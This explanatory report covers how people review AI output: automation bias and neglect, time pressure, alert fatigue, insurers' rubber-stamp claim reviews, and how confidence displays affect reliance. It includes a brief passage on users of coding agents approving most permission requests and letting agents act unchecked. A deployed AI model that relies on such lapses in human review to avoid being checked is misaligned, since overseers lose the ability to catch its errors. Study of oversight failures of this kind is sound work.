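The physicians treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician saw the label, chose whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels did not predict how patients responded to the drug. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in both groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it.

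Physicians gave the drug to 89.3% of the patients with the "high" label and 55.7% of those with the "low" label. About 13 of the 30 "low" patients therefore went without a drug that worked, which at those recovery rates means six or seven fewer recoveries. Afterwards, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for "high" patients and 51 for "low" patients. The correct rating was 50 for both, so they were almost exactly right about the "low" patients, whom they had treated less often.

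The second experiment was the same except that the drug had no effect, with 70% of patients recovering whether or not they took it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78.3% of "high" patients and 36.8% of "low" ones. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 respectively, when the correct rating was zero.

The physicians' own choices helped hide the problem. In the second experiment, they treated an average of about 23 "high" patients and 11 "low" ones, so they would have seen roughly 16 "high" patients recover after taking the drug and only eight "low" ones. Anyone counting recoveries would conclude that the labels were sound. To detect the problem, physicians had to compare recovery rates, including the rate among untreated patients, but following the labels left them with only six or seven untreated "high" patients. People learn less from outcome feedback when the AI has already influenced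 which outcomes they see.

In the first experiment, neither the physicians' rating of the AI's reliability nor their general attitude to AI predicted how often they gave the drug, so asking them about trust would not have identified those most at risk.

Vinas and colleagues discuss a more charitable reading. Doctors learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to, and nobody told these doctors whether the AI had passed any tests. The disease was invented, so they had no medical knowledge to check the labels against, and following them at the start was reasonable. Their final ratings, after 60 outcomes, are harder to defend, but a doctor in practice would have had a patient history, other test results and colleagues to ask.

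### When experts reject good advice

The physicians who followed false labels were professionals, but professionals also reject correct advice. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the tutors resisted wrong verdicts better than the online participants did but were less accurate overall because they rejected more right ones. In a set of 20 verdicts, the average tutor avoided 1.4 of the AI's four mistakes and overruled 3.3 of its 16 right verdicts, while the average online participant avoided one mistake and overruled 2.1 right verdicts.

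The tutors scored 70.3% and the online participants 74.2%, both well below the 80% they would have scored by accepting every verdict from the AI. Because the AI was wrong 20% of the time, people had to reject wrong advice more than four times as often as right advice to beat it. The tutors rejected wrong advice only 1.7 times as often as right advice, and the online participants 1.8 times.

However, the tutors are weak examples of experts. Their average age was 22, and without AI they did no better than the online participants, so their scepticism did not reflect greater skill, at least on this task.

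The published report *Third annual transplant AI symposium* describes a better test, a randomized study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, which Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School presented at the meeting. The AI outperformed 78% of the radiologists on one measure of accuracy and 90% on another, yet giving them its output did not improve their performance on average. His team attributed this to "automation neglect", meaning that the radiologists gave the AI's assessment less weight than it deserved. Rajpurkar also warned that the average can conceal differences between doctors, because the same system may help some and harm others.

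In the GPT-4 trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Some of the 16-point gap may have arisen because doctors never got the right advice out of the model, as happened to many users in Bean and colleagues' trial, rather than because they rejected it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians using a version of GPT customized for collaboration scored 9.9 points higher than clinicians with conventional resources when the AI's opinion came first, and 6.8 points higher when it came second. Professionals can evidently use a model's knowledge when the tool suits the way they work.

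Distrust of algorithms is still common. Medical Economics, a trade magazine, reports that roughly 75% of studies on the subject have found it, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts. Clinicians at Penda Health in Kenya told researchers that they lost confidence in an AI tool when its responses didn't fit, and *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that many of its beneficial recommendations were ignored. Experts who have seen a tool give nonsensical answers have good reason to discount it, but they may then dismiss a correct warning.

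### Better than a person alone, worse than the AI alone

Single experiments can be unrepresentative, so it helps to pool them. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To put different tasks on one scale, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples.

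On average, people with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the person or the AI did better alone (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 worse). If measured performance were the only concern, it would have been better on average to use just the stronger of the two.

Both results can be true because a weak performer gains from nearly any use of a strong adviser. In one experiment in the analysis, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. People could get the same 14-point gain over working alone without any ability to recognize the AI's mistakes, by taking its answer on a random 78% of the reviews and using their own judgment on the rest.

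The same researchers had used the same interface and AI accuracy in a bird identification task. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73% and the pair 90%. Choosing randomly between a person's answers and the AI's can't produce a score above both, so these people must have had some idea of when to trust themselves.

The wider data show the same split. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to overrule the machine. That is plausible, but their analysis compares different experiments and doesn't test it. Some of the split may also be simple arithmetic, as in the invented example where the customs officers fell behind a more accurate AI without judging any worse.

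The benchmark is also slightly harsh because it uses the higher of the two scores. When the person and the AI are about equally good, part of the winner's lead on any one test is luck. This could explain some small losses, but hardly an average loss of 0.54 where the AI was ahead of the person. A Medical Economics article cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than the AI alone.

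These results do not mean that an employer should remove the person. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that full automation may be impossible for legal, ethical or safety reasons, and the question then is whether the AI helps the person. People usually did better with the AI than without it. The experiments also scored outcomes such as accuracy and quality on set tasks, so they could not measure how well a person handles a case that no one had thought to include.

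Most of the results came from decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, and the average for these was a loss of 0.27. For tasks that involved creating something, the average was a gain of 0.19. Only 34 results were of that kind, and the gain alone could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Writing lets people divide the work by keeping good paragraphs and fixing bad ones, whereas they can only accept or reject a yes/no verdict.

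In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, a study from an intensive care unit, healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of written explanations about end-of-life care. An estimated 85.4% of the AI drafts that physicians had revised scored 4 or more, compared with 64.6% of texts by physicians alone and 53.3% of texts by the AI alone. The study covered a single hospital and used invented scenarios, and the ratings don't show that the physicians caught every error in the drafts.

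### Do the older experiments apply to current models?

The experiments in the 2024 analysis appeared before July 2023, so few could have involved anything like a current chatbot. The pattern may also have been fading. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023 alone.

A much larger follow-up suggests that the pair's shortfall has not faded. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered only generative AI and drew on 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Across 1,955 results, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below the better of the person or the AI alone (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18). That interval overlaps heavily with the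 earlier one, so it is unclear whether the gap has grown.

The new analysis also has weaknesses. AI agents searched for the papers, screened them and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Fewer than a tenth of the results included a test of the AI alone, and experimenters who ran one may differ from those who didn't. The analysis included only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes months, so the newest models will be scarce even in a collection from October 2026. If newer models outperform people on more tasks, more jobs will resemble the hotel-review task rather than the bird task.

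In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) examined how much people could still add to an AI's performance. They tested GPT-5-mini and more than 420 online participants on questions from nine existing collections, which covered knowledge, factual accuracy, reading long documents and detecting deception. After dropping one collection that was too easy for the AI, they compared results on 952 questions. GPT-5-mini got 68.9% right, while the majority answer among the people who saw each question was right 49.9% of the time.

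In this part of the study, people and the AI answered separately, without any advice, and a rule chose between their answers based on their confidence. The combination scored 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the AI alone. People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so a perfect rule would have scored 77.8%. The actual rule achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when wrong as when right.

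The researchers then showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%, but the difference between them and the AI was less than one of the 122 test questions. Accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestion was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller rise could have been chance. People got better at accepting right answers, but there was little sign that they got better at catching wrong ones.

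Breaking questions into parts and giving people the parts on which the AI was unsure raised their accuracy by 25 points on questions about long documents, but did not help them detect deception. This may be because the parts covered what a conversation was about but left out the signs that someone was lying.

The participants were members of the public, and their questions included graduate-level science. Specialists would presumably be right more often where the AI was wrong, while a stronger model than GPT-5-mini would leave them fewer errors to correct. People's majority answer beat the AI in only one of the eight remaining collections, a test of spotting deception. The majority scored 83.3% and the AI 81.7%, a difference of one question out of 60.

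## What do time pressure and heavy caseloads do to human review?

The doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had 75 minutes for six cases, or about 12 minutes each. Few people who work through a queue of AI output get that long per item. Checking advice usually takes longer than accepting it, but the experiments only partly support the expectation that people check less when they are rushed.

Rosbach and colleagues studied 28 pathology experts, just over half of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images of tissue. Laboratories need this figure before some genetic tests, because a sample with too few tumour cells can produce a falsely reassuring result. Each expert judged 20 images alone and then, two weeks later, the same 20 with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, a ten-second countdown ran during half of the images.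 The AI was a real model that did very well on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

The AI reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But it also moved slightly more estimates to the wrong side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing, than to the right side. In 38 of the 560 aided estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been on the right side alone followed the AI to the wrong side, which the researchers counted as over-reliance. In 29 others, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

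Time pressure did not change how often the AI overturned a right answer, which happened in 19 of 280 estimates with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it. But the experts' reliance on the AI, measured with the normalised weight of advice, rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure (p = 0.017). The two results are compatible because the count of overturned answers includes only changes that cross the 25% threshold. An expert who moves from 40% to 60% because of the AI has relied on it heavily but is not counted.

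The overturned answers were also further from the truth under time pressure, missing it by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without time pressure. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, the team's shorter account (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024), reports that reliance in those cases was 0.65 with the countdown and 0.58 without it. This pattern could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 such cases in each condition and their errors varied widely.

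Experience mattered about as much as the countdown. The researchers sorted participants into four brackets of experience, from under five years to over 15, and reliance was 0.06 lower with each step up. A countdown is also an unusual kind of pressure for a pathologist. The researchers point out that in practice the pressure comes from the number of specimens waiting.

### Changing more answers without accepting more errors

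The countdown in the pathology study had little effect on accuracy with AI help. Shorter times had a clearer effect in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025). The researchers showed 129 online participants 78 pairs of faces and asked whether each pair showed the same person, as a border officer does when checking a passport. The faces disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. Participants gave an answer, saw the result from a simulated facial recognition system and then gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

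People changed their answer on 17.7% of pairs in the two-second condition and 14.8% in the ten-second condition. Most of this difference may come from people correcting more mistakes rather than deferring more to the system. A calculation from the published averages puts the accuracy of their first answers at about 63% after two seconds and 68% after ten. Worse first answers meant more disagreements with an accurate system, and so more chances to switch. By a rough calculation, people switched in a little under half of their disagreements at either speed.

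Time pressure did not detectably increase how often people accepted the system's errors, but the test was weak because the system made only two errors in each condition. When the system was wrong, seeing its verdict lowered people's accuracy by 44% in relative terms after a two-second look, 45% after five seconds and 31% after ten. This fits the researchers' prediction that people accept more errors when rushed, but it could also be noise. In every condition, people using the system scored between 77.6% and 79.8%, much worse than the system alone.

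*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) included many more AI errors. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to each alien's symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Accepting either of the last two counted as over-reliance, which is a broader definition than one that counts only wrong advice.

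In the main comparison, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, either with no timer or with one that recommended a minute per puzzle. When the AI's advice appeared along with the puzzle, over-reliance rose from 41% without the timer to 59% with it. When people had to answer before seeing the advice, it rose from 36% to 44%, a smaller and less certain increase. The timer lowered accuracy from 66% to 51% among people with no AI, but by only about three points in either group with AI. The AI therefore offset most of the accuracy lost to hurrying, even though people accepted more of its bad advice.

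An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, found no significant rise in over-reliance. Each person alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the timer. People who had worked with the timer stayed fast after it was removed, which made its effect harder to measure. If the same happens at work, reviewers who learn to hurry during a busy week may keep hurrying after their caseload falls.

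### Bonuses, penalties and drones

Employers could try to offset haste by penalizing mistakes. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, had about 300 people spot fake hotel reviews with help from an AI that was wrong on half of the reviews they saw. Everyone could earn 50 cents for a right answer. In one condition they also lost 80 cents for a wrong answer, and in another they earned the 50 cents only if they answered within 30 seconds.

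The penalty made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer over the advice, but had little effect on how well they did. The time limit lowered accuracy. People rushed more than they needed to, finishing in about 20 seconds on average, and one admitted that they just went with the AI's decision in the timed cases.

Haduong and Smith conclude that the time limit made people rely more on the AI, but their measures don't fully support this. If people had simply deferred more, they would have corrected more of their wrong first answers when the AI was right. Instead, with both kinds of explanation tested, people under time pressure corrected fewer of those answers and also abandoned more right ones when the AI was wrong. This looks more like careless judgment than deference, but neither change was statistically significant in the regressions, so both may be due to chance.

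Time pressure might also change how people feel about a decision without changing what they decide. In *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025) had 36 Belgian military cadets and officers play drone operators who decide whether to attack. Participants had either 15 seconds or four to decide, and an AI advised them in some trials. On a scale from −100 to 100, their sense of responsibility fell slightly, from 75.2 without the AI to 69.1 with it, and from 73.3 with 15 seconds to 70.8 with four. The researchers report no effect of time pressure on how often participants attacked. They don't report how often participants followed bad advice, so the study provides little evidence about over-reliance.

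Salatino and colleagues describe an experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which people used automated advice to assign unmanned vehicles to missions. Participants caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds to decide than when they had 25.

### Why the experiments disagree

Researchers disagree about how to interpret some of the evidence. Rieger and Manzey ran luggage-screening experiments in which people had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray. Rosbach and colleagues cite that work to show that people rely less on automation when time is short, whereas Salatino and colleagues cite it to warn that hurried people agree with many incorrect recommendations. Part of the confusion comes from assuming that reliance, accepted errors and overall accuracy always change together.

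Differences in how easily people could check the advice probably explain some of the disagreement. In the alien task, people could verify any recommendation by working through the rules, but puzzles took well over a minute on average without a timer. The timer made checking harder, and over-reliance rose. In the face-matching task, nobody could check the advice because the faces had already disappeared. People who had looked for ten seconds had a better memory of the faces, but they couldn't look again either. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, observed the checking itself and found that people searched less of an image when they were short of time, and also when they had an automated aid.

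The order of advice matters because hurried people tend to do whatever takes least effort, which is to accept the AI's answer if it is already on the screen, or to keep their own if they have already given one. This would explain why time pressure raised over-reliance more in the alien task when the advice came first. It also fits a study by Cao and colleagues, summarised by Swaroop and colleagues. People given less time to reconsider after seeing the advice usually relied on it less, while having less time to look at the problem beforehand had no consistent effect. In the luggage experiments, time pressure worsened the performance of people with an aid when its advice came before their own inspection, but not when it came after.

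Task difficulty also matters. Hua and colleagues first found no significant effects with an easier set of faces, probably because people did well enough alone to need little help. On the harder set, 33% of participants who had only guessed switched to a wrong verdict, compared with 6.7% of those who had felt sure. Time pressure can make an easy case hard, but it will have little effect on a case that a person can settle at a glance.

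Relying more on automation under pressure can also be sensible. In a simulated drone search for targets, reported in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, hurried people depended more on the automation. This improved the results when the automation was highly reliable and worsened them when it wasn't. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes earlier work by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time ignored a highly reliable aid and did worse than it would have done alone, while hurried people followed it and did as well or better. People can also use a tool more often without deferring to it. When Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues put people planning missile strikes under time pressure, the planners used the automation more but showed no significant change in how they solved the problem.

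So an employer can't assume that a deadline will or won't make reviewers accept more of the AI's errors. The risk seems greatest when reviewers see the AI's advice before judging the case themselves, checking the advice is slow, and the AI is often wrong.

### False alarms, long shifts and rare errors

All of these experiments were short, and most applied time pressure to one case at a time. A heavy caseload can cause reviewers other problems, even without a time limit.

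Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop responding to warnings after too many of them. False alarms are part of the cause. Operators who get many of them begin to ignore the system, which Huegli (2021) describes as the cry-wolf effect in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, a study of airport security screeners. Parasuraman and Riley warned that even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when real events are rare. Suppose 10 bags in 10,000 contain explosives, and a detector catches nine of them but also goes off for 5% of the harmless bags. It will produce about 509 alarms, of which nine are real. A screener who clears all of the flagged bags will be right about 98% of them but will miss all nine that contain explosives.

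In their 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of hospital drug warnings. Many of those overrides were probably right, since clinicians should ignore warnings about harmless drug combinations. But ignoring warnings can become a habit, and a clinician may then dismiss an important one.

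Attention also declines over a long watch. In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search*, which grew out of concern about wartime radar operators. People watched a pointer move around a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. After about half an hour, they began missing more of these. A reviewer who approves one correct AI draft after another is also watching for a rare event, though the work is less monotonous.

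People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even in short sessions. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in images made to resemble packed luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

*Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* notes that the frequency of targets changes screeners' response bias (how readily they answer yes), not their ability to tell a target from a harmless item. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless bags needs stronger evidence before stopping the next one. This is reasonable up to a point, because a doubtful shape is less likely to be a gun when guns are rare, but it also means that screeners miss a larger share of the guns that do appear. The same could happen to people reviewing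 an AI that is nearly always right, although searching an image differs from checking a paragraph of text for a false claim.

### A better model can leave less for reviewers to do

Suppose an insurer reviews 10,000 AI recommendations a month. The old model gets 500 wrong, and reviewers catch 60% of those. The insurer then buys a better model that gets 20 wrong, but reviewers catch only 20% of those because errors are now rare.

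| Per 10,000 cases | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI | 500 | 20 |
| Share caught by reviewers | 60% | 20% |
| Errors caught | 300 | 4 |
| Errors that remain | 200 | 16 |
| Review time per error caught, at two minutes a case | 67 minutes | 83 hours |

Customers are far better off with the new model, since 16 errors reach them instead of 200. But reviewers now read 2,500 cases for each error they catch, up from about 33. If they had stayed as alert as before, they would have caught 12 errors and missed eight.

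The table leaves out mistaken overrides. If all errors are equally serious and reviewers wrongly overturn five of the new model's 9,980 correct recommendations, they introduce more errors than the four they catch. The insurer would then be paying for 333 hours of review a month that makes its decisions slightly worse.

Managers may not notice, because the number of errors reaching customers has fallen by 92%. They could easily credit the human reviewers for an improvement that came from the model. They could also conclude from the small number of complaints that each reviewer can handle more cases.

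### How review becomes routine approval

Staffing limits how much anyone can check. Suppose the senior programmers at a company have a total of 20 hours a week to review their colleagues' code. If 40 proposed changes come in, they can spend half an hour on each. Management tells everyone to produce more with AI, and the number of changes rises to 120. Unless the company hires more reviewers or gives the existing ones more time, the reviewers have ten minutes for each change. They may also know less about each one, because the colleague who submitted the code didn't write all of it and may not be able to explain it.

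Quotas can put reviewers who catch errors at a disadvantage. If a claims reviewer has to close 120 cases in an eight-hour day, each case gets four minutes. If approving takes one click but rejecting requires a 12-minute form, each rejection uses up the time for three other cases. A conscientious reviewer falls behind, while someone who approves everything meets the target with hours to spare. Preselecting "approve" or letting reviewers approve a whole page at once also encourages approval, and a company can create all these incentives without wanting careless reviews.

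ProPublica's 2023 investigation, *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, describes a system called PxDx at Cigna, a large American health insurer. The system compared the diagnosis on each claim with the tests and procedures that Cigna would cover for it, and company doctors signed off on denying the claims that didn't match. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that it took ten seconds to sign off on 50 denials at a time.

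Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It has said that PxDx is a simple sorting tool that doesn't use AI and that it speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It has also said that the reviews don't deny anyone care because they happen after treatment. Patients can still be left with the bill, and the arrangement has the same weakness whether or not the software counts as AI. In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed parts of a proposed class action over the system and let other parts go ahead.

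Coding agents, which write and run software with some independence, can tire a reviewer in an afternoon, because many of them ask permission before they edit a file or run a command. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93% of these requests, and warns that people stop paying close attention to what they approve. The approval rate doesn't measure how often that happens, because careful and careless users could have the same rate.

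Many users eventually stop reviewing individual requests. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic found that new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. This may be a better use of their attention than approving each request, but the figures don't show whether they interrupted at the right moments.

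### What review time can and cannot prove

Time records are easy to collect, and a very short average review time is strong evidence that people didn't read the cases. If a proper review of a claim takes at least two minutes, an average of 1.2 seconds means that at most 1% of Cigna's claims could have been properly reviewed, even if the doctors spent no time on the rest. The short average doesn't prove that the denials were wrong. A rule that rejects claims with the wrong code may be right nearly every time, in which case the doctor's signature adds little besides the appearance of medical judgment.

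Short reviews can be good when the task is quick. Pathologists normally estimate tumour cells with a brief look because counting them would take too long. Hua and colleagues report that people usually match faces in five or six seconds when nobody hurries them. Any minimum review time therefore has to be based on how long competent people need to do the task properly.

A long review time is weaker evidence than a short one of how carefully someone checked a case, because the reviewer may have left it open over lunch. Even when people spend the extra time thinking, they may not benefit from it. Participants in Haduong and Smith's experiment took 40% longer when they had money to lose, with no apparent benefit.

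A record of what the reviewer looked at is more useful. In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021), participants had to move the mouse over an X-ray to uncover it, so the researchers could see how much of the bag each person had inspected before deciding. An office system could log whether a reviewer opened the medical record or ran the code. A reviewer who never opened the record can't have checked the advice against it, though opening it doesn't guarantee that they noticed the problem.

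Spending more time on the cases the AI gets wrong does not guarantee that reviewers will catch its errors. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study by Levy and colleagues in which people labelling clinical notes spent longer on the items where the AI was wrong, perhaps because they sensed a problem. They still mislabelled more of those items than the ones where the AI was right.

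## How should an AI's uncertainty be shown?

Reviewers who can't check every case need to know which ones to check. Showing the AI's uncertainty could help them choose, but only if the figure shown is accurate and they understand what it refers to.

Suppose maintenance software advises a factory to keep a pump running for another week. The software's overall accuracy on the factory's pumps is 92%. Its confidence that this pump will last the week is 80%, so the probability of a breakdown is 20%. The severity of a breakdown depends on the pump, and could range from a ruined £50 seal to a flooded workshop.

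An engineer may mistake a displayed "92%" for this pump's chance of lasting, or read an 80% chance of lasting as an 80% chance of failure because it appears beside the words "pump failure". Even an engineer who reads both figures correctly can make the wrong decision by following advice just because it is probably right. If a flood would cost £50,000 and an early repair £2,000, a 20% chance of failure gives running the pump an expected loss of 20% × £50,000 = £10,000, so the engineer should stop it for repair even though it will probably last.

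In *Investigating the Impact of Confidence Scores in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, Markus, Daling and colleagues (2025) distinguish global uncertainty information, which is the AI's overall accuracy, from local uncertainty information, which is its confidence in each case. Only local information can help a user decide which recommendation to doubt. Global information may also fail to persuade people to use a good system. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants learned that an AI had been right about 76% of the time. After seeing its answers, they scored 49.8%. If the AI was as accurate on their questions, they would have scored far higher by copying it. People who were more confident in their first answer were less likely to switch, and each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of switching by about 42%.

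### When 90% means 16%

Accuracy figures are especially misleading when the event is rare. For example, a model that looks for a disease affecting 2% of patients might have 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, meaning that it flags 90% of the people who are ill and clears 90% of those who are healthy.

| Per 1,000 patients | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
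| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 900 of the 1,000 patients correctly, so its developer can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy. But only 18 of its 116 alerts, about 16%, are correct. A doctor who reads each alert as a 90% chance of illness overestimates the chance almost sixfold.

The alerts are still useful because they identify a group whose risk is 16% instead of 2%. Whether 16% is high enough to act on depends on how serious the disease is and how dangerous the response is. It easily justifies a blood test for a disease that is fatal if untreated, but it probably doesn't justify a dangerous operation.

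The share of alerts that are true also depends on how many of the patients are ill. In a specialist clinic where 20% of patients are ill, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 260 alerts per 1,000 patients, of which 180 (69%) would be true. A hospital with a different proportion of ill patients would mislead its doctors if it copied the clinic's display and showed "69%" on every alert.

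### Checking the stated confidence

Calibration is how closely a system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. If a well-calibrated system gives 300 answers at 70% confidence, about 210 of them will be right.

To check this, testers need cases with known answers. They group the cases by stated confidence and compare each group's confidence with its accuracy. These are invented results for software that sorts an insurer's letters:

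| Stated confidence | Letters | Sorted correctly | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 540 | 90% | 0 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
| 50% | 100 | 30 | 30% | 20 points |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, which weights each group's gap by its share of the cases:

expected calibration error = (0.6 × 0) + (0.3 × 10) + (0.1 × 20) = 5 points

The average gap is just five points because the software is overconfident only about letters that are difficult for it, which are the ones where staff most need a warning. Testers should therefore check each group as well as the average, and they need enough cases in each. In a group of 100 letters, chance alone could move the 30% up or down by about nine points.

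Good calibration alone doesn't make a display useful. The software sorts 750 of the 1,000 letters correctly, so attaching 75% to every letter would be perfectly calibrated, but nobody could use that figure to choose which letters to check. GPT-5-mini had a similar flaw in Xu and colleagues' study, where it was about as confident when wrong as when right.

Displaying an AI's confidence can do harm when the model is poor. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023), 135 people sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, first alone and then with help from one of three image classifiers. Some participants saw only the classifier's top answer, while others saw all 16 categories, with darker green for higher confidence.

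With the most accurate classifier, the shading raised the odds of a right final answer by 14%. With the least accurate one, the shading lowered those odds by 23% and raised the odds of people switching from their first answer by 56%. This happened even though participants learned the right answer after every photograph and so could have discovered that the classifier was bad.

The least accurate classifier was also the worst calibrated. Tejeda Lemus and colleagues suspect that its confidence misled people, but they can't separate the effects of poor calibration and poor accuracy. The shaded display also showed people more alternatives, which may have encouraged some of the switching.

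### Numbers, colours and ranges

Percentages seem to help somewhat when the AI is better than its users. In *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, Vasudevanallur Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023) asked 201 online participants to identify plants and animals in images using an AI's ranked list of labels. About half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each label. This group got 57% of the images right, compared with 52% for those who saw only the ranking, and was hardly any more confident. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by one percentage point in this group and by five in the other.

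But anyone who chose the AI's first label every time would have scored 59%. The percentages may have persuaded people to take the first label more often without helping them notice when it was wrong. Scores also varied less among the people who saw percentages, as they would if more of them were copying the AI.

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) of RWTH Aachen University compared numbers with colours in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*. In their experiment, 104 people played customer service agents at a company selling Wi-Fi adapters. For each of ten emails, an AI ranked eight prepared replies, and the participant chose one. Half of the participants saw a decimal beside each reply, and half saw a traffic light. All of them knew that the AI's first choice was right 80% of the time. For the two emails where it was wrong, the right reply was ranked second.

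In one of those two cases, the AI gave its wrong first choice a score of 0.50 and the right reply 0.24, which the traffic lights showed as yellow and red. Among people shown decimals, 51 of 53 chose correctly, compared with 43 of 51 among those shown traffic lights. In the other case, the scores were 0.57 and 0.43, and both lights were yellow. This time people shown traffic lights did better, with 45 of 51 choosing correctly, compared with 35 of 53 among those shown decimals.

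The colour thresholds probably explain much of this. The two yellow lights made the replies look equally good and left people to read them properly, while the decimals still showed which one scored higher. In the other email, the red light made the right reply look bad. An even split among the eight replies would give each 0.125, so 0.24 was a fairly high score. A percentage is hard to interpret without knowing how many options share the total. An option at 50% is tied if there are two options, but probably far ahead if there are ten.

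The study is too small to settle which form is better. Only two emails tested how people handled the AI's errors, and one may have been harder than the other. People shown decimals also did better on a third email (51 of 53, against 41 of 51), and Markus and colleagues don't know why. They found no significant difference in workload. Every group saw some display of uncertainty, so either form could be better or worse than showing none.

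When the advice is an estimate, a range is the natural way to show its uncertainty. In Rosbach and colleagues' pathology study, the important question was whether at least 25% of the cells came from a tumour. If the estimate is 30% with a range of 20% to 40%, the pathologist can see that the true figure may be below 25%. If the range is 28% to 32% and is reliable, counting more cells probably won't change the decision.

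Showing a forecast's uncertainty, for example as a range, can make users less confident in their decisions. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found this effect among people who used a forecast to plan staffing, although earlier studies of prediction intervals had found the opposite. Adding the forecast's past performance to the screen did not significantly restore the planners' confidence. Their confidence had no significant relationship with how well they did the task, so choosing the display that made them most confident would not necessarily lead to better schedules.

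Users' confidence can also rise with the AI's. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, participants' confidence in their own decisions was about 0.25 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high, but only about 0.14 points higher when its advice was right.

### When a language model sounds sure

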